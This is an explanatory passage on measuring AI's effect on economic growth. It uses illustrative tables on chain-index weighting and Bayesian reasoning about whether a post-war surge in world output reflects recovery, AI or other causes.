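Fast-growing products can also lose their influence on total growth as they become cheaper, because a chain index weights each product by what people spend on it. Suppose AI services start at 2 percent of spending, their price halves every year, and everything else stays the same. The table shows how total growth depends on how strongly buyers respond to the falling price, measured by the elasticity of demand.

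| Elasticity of demand | Yearly growth in use of AI | AI's share of spending after five years | Total growth, first year | Total growth, sixth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 1.25 | 138% | 4.6% | 1.9% | 4.5% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, AI use grows by 41 percent every year but soon adds almost nothing to total growth, because people already have nearly as much of the service as they want and more of it is worth little to them. The amount of computing or the number of questions answered could therefore surge while GDP correctly showed no surge. Spending on AI is a better guide to its weight in the economy, as long as people pay for it.

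### A worked case: 7 percent growth after a war

Suppose a war disrupts shipping and energy supplies, and world output falls by 3 percent, from 100 to 97. The next year trade resumes and output grows by 7 percent, to 103.8.

Growth of 7 percent is more than three standard deviations above the 1990–2019 average. It exceeds both the one-year threshold of 5.0 percent and the 5.7 percent threshold that includes the pandemic years, so ordinary variation is a poor explanation for it.

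Output was 100 before the war and is now 103.8, so the prior-peak rule, which measures growth from the previous high, gives only 3.8 percent. If output had grown 3 percent a year since before the war, it would now be 106.1, so it is still about 2 percent below trend. Recovery could therefore explain the whole 7 percent rise. The pandemic rebound was very similar.

That doesn't prove that it did, because AI could have added to a weaker recovery. Suppose the detailed figures then show three things:

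- Growth was fastest in the countries that had lost the most output.
- Hours worked rose by 4 percent, so output per hour rose by only 2.9 percent.
- Heavy users of AI sped up no more than other industries.

All of these fit recovery better than AI. If real interest rates also rose and labor's share fell, that shouldn't count much for either explanation. A war could easily cause both, since governments borrow to rebuild and pay often lags behind energy prices.

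Bayes' rule combines such evidence into a probability for each explanation:

new probability = starting probability × chance of the evidence under that explanation / total of the same product over all explanations

The three possible explanations for the unusual part of growth are recovery, AI, and other causes, such as a resource boom or an error in the figures. The numbers in the table are illustrative. The starting probabilities are those of someone who knows about the slump but hasn't yet seen the growth figure. The chance of such fast growth under recovery is 20 percent because only one of the five global recessions since 1960 had a rebound close to 7 percent.

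| Illustrative numbers | Recovery | AI | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of growth near 7% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| **Probability after the growth figure** | 90% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Chance of the detailed evidence | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| **Probability after the detailed evidence** | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of a second year near 7% | 1% | 50% | 15% |
| **Probability after the second year** | 50% | 42% | 8% |

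For recovery, multiplying the prior probability by the likelihood of the growth figure gives 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. The products for AI and other causes are 0.015 and 0.005, so the total is 0.20 and recovery's new probability is 0.18/0.20, or 90 percent. The growth figure hardly changes the probabilities, because fast growth was expected after a slump.

Suppose instead that hours worked had been flat and growth had been concentrated among heavy users of AI. The chance of seeing that pattern would be 50 percent if AI caused the surge, 5 percent if recovery did and 10 percent if something else did. AI's probability would then have risen to 44 percent instead of falling to 2 percent, but recovery would still have been slightly more likely, at 53 percent.

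### A second year at 7 percent

Another year of 7 percent growth takes output to 111.1. The earlier peak is now 103.8, so the prior-peak rule no longer removes any of the growth. Output is also 1.6 percent above the 109.3 it would have reached on the old trend.

Recovery could still account for much of the second year's growth, since returning to the trend would have required 5.3 percent. But after both 2009 and 2020, world growth went back to about 3 percent in the second year without regaining the old trend. In the table, recovery therefore has only a 1 percent chance of producing a second year of growth near 7 percent. A new technology that had raised growth once would be much more likely to do so again.

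The probability that AI is causing the surge rises from 2 to 42 percent, which is a large change but not enough to settle the question. If new industry and country data showed the pattern expected from AI, the probability would rise to 86 percent, using the same likelihoods as before. If they showed the recovery pattern again, it would fall to about 14 percent. Both figures are somewhat too extreme because they treat the second year's data as independent of the first, although the same industries and countries would probably show much the same pattern in both years.

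The result also depends on the starting probabilities. Someone who began with a 0.5 percent chance for AI, and assigned the difference to recovery, would reach about 6 percent after the second year of fast growth. Someone who began with 20 percent would reach 77 percent. Two people could therefore agree on the evidence and still disagree about the cause, so it would help if they wrote down their starting probabilities before the surge.

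### A single year at 15 percent

If growth in the year after the same slump were 15 percent instead of 7, output would rise from 97 to 111.6. Growth would be ten standard deviations above average, and output would be 11.6 percent above the old peak and about 5 percent above the old trend. A complete return to trend would require growth of only 9.4 percent.

Keep the same starting probabilities, and suppose the chance of a year of growth near 15 percent is 0.01 percent under recovery, 1 percent under AI and 0.1 percent under other causes. After one such year, the probability is 78 percent that AI is the cause, 14 percent that recovery is and 8 percent that something else is. A single year at 15 percent can therefore be stronger evidence for AI than two years at 7 percent.

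These chances are much harder to estimate than the earlier ones, because nothing like this has happened in the yearly world data. If the chance of 15 percent growth under AI were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the probability that AI was the cause would be only 26 percent, and recovery would be the most likely explanation at 47 percent. Detailed evidence would then matter more than the exact growth rate. If growth were concentrated among heavy users of AI, with the same chances as before, the probability that AI was the cause would rise from 26 to 72 percent.

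Before doing any of this, a researcher should check whether the growth is real. If a few large economies changed the base year for their figures, as Nigeria did, reported world growth could rise by several points. The slump might also have been smaller than first reported, since statisticians have trouble collecting figures during a war. If output had fallen by 1 percent rather than 3, the same level of output a year later would mean growth of 12.7 percent instead of 15.
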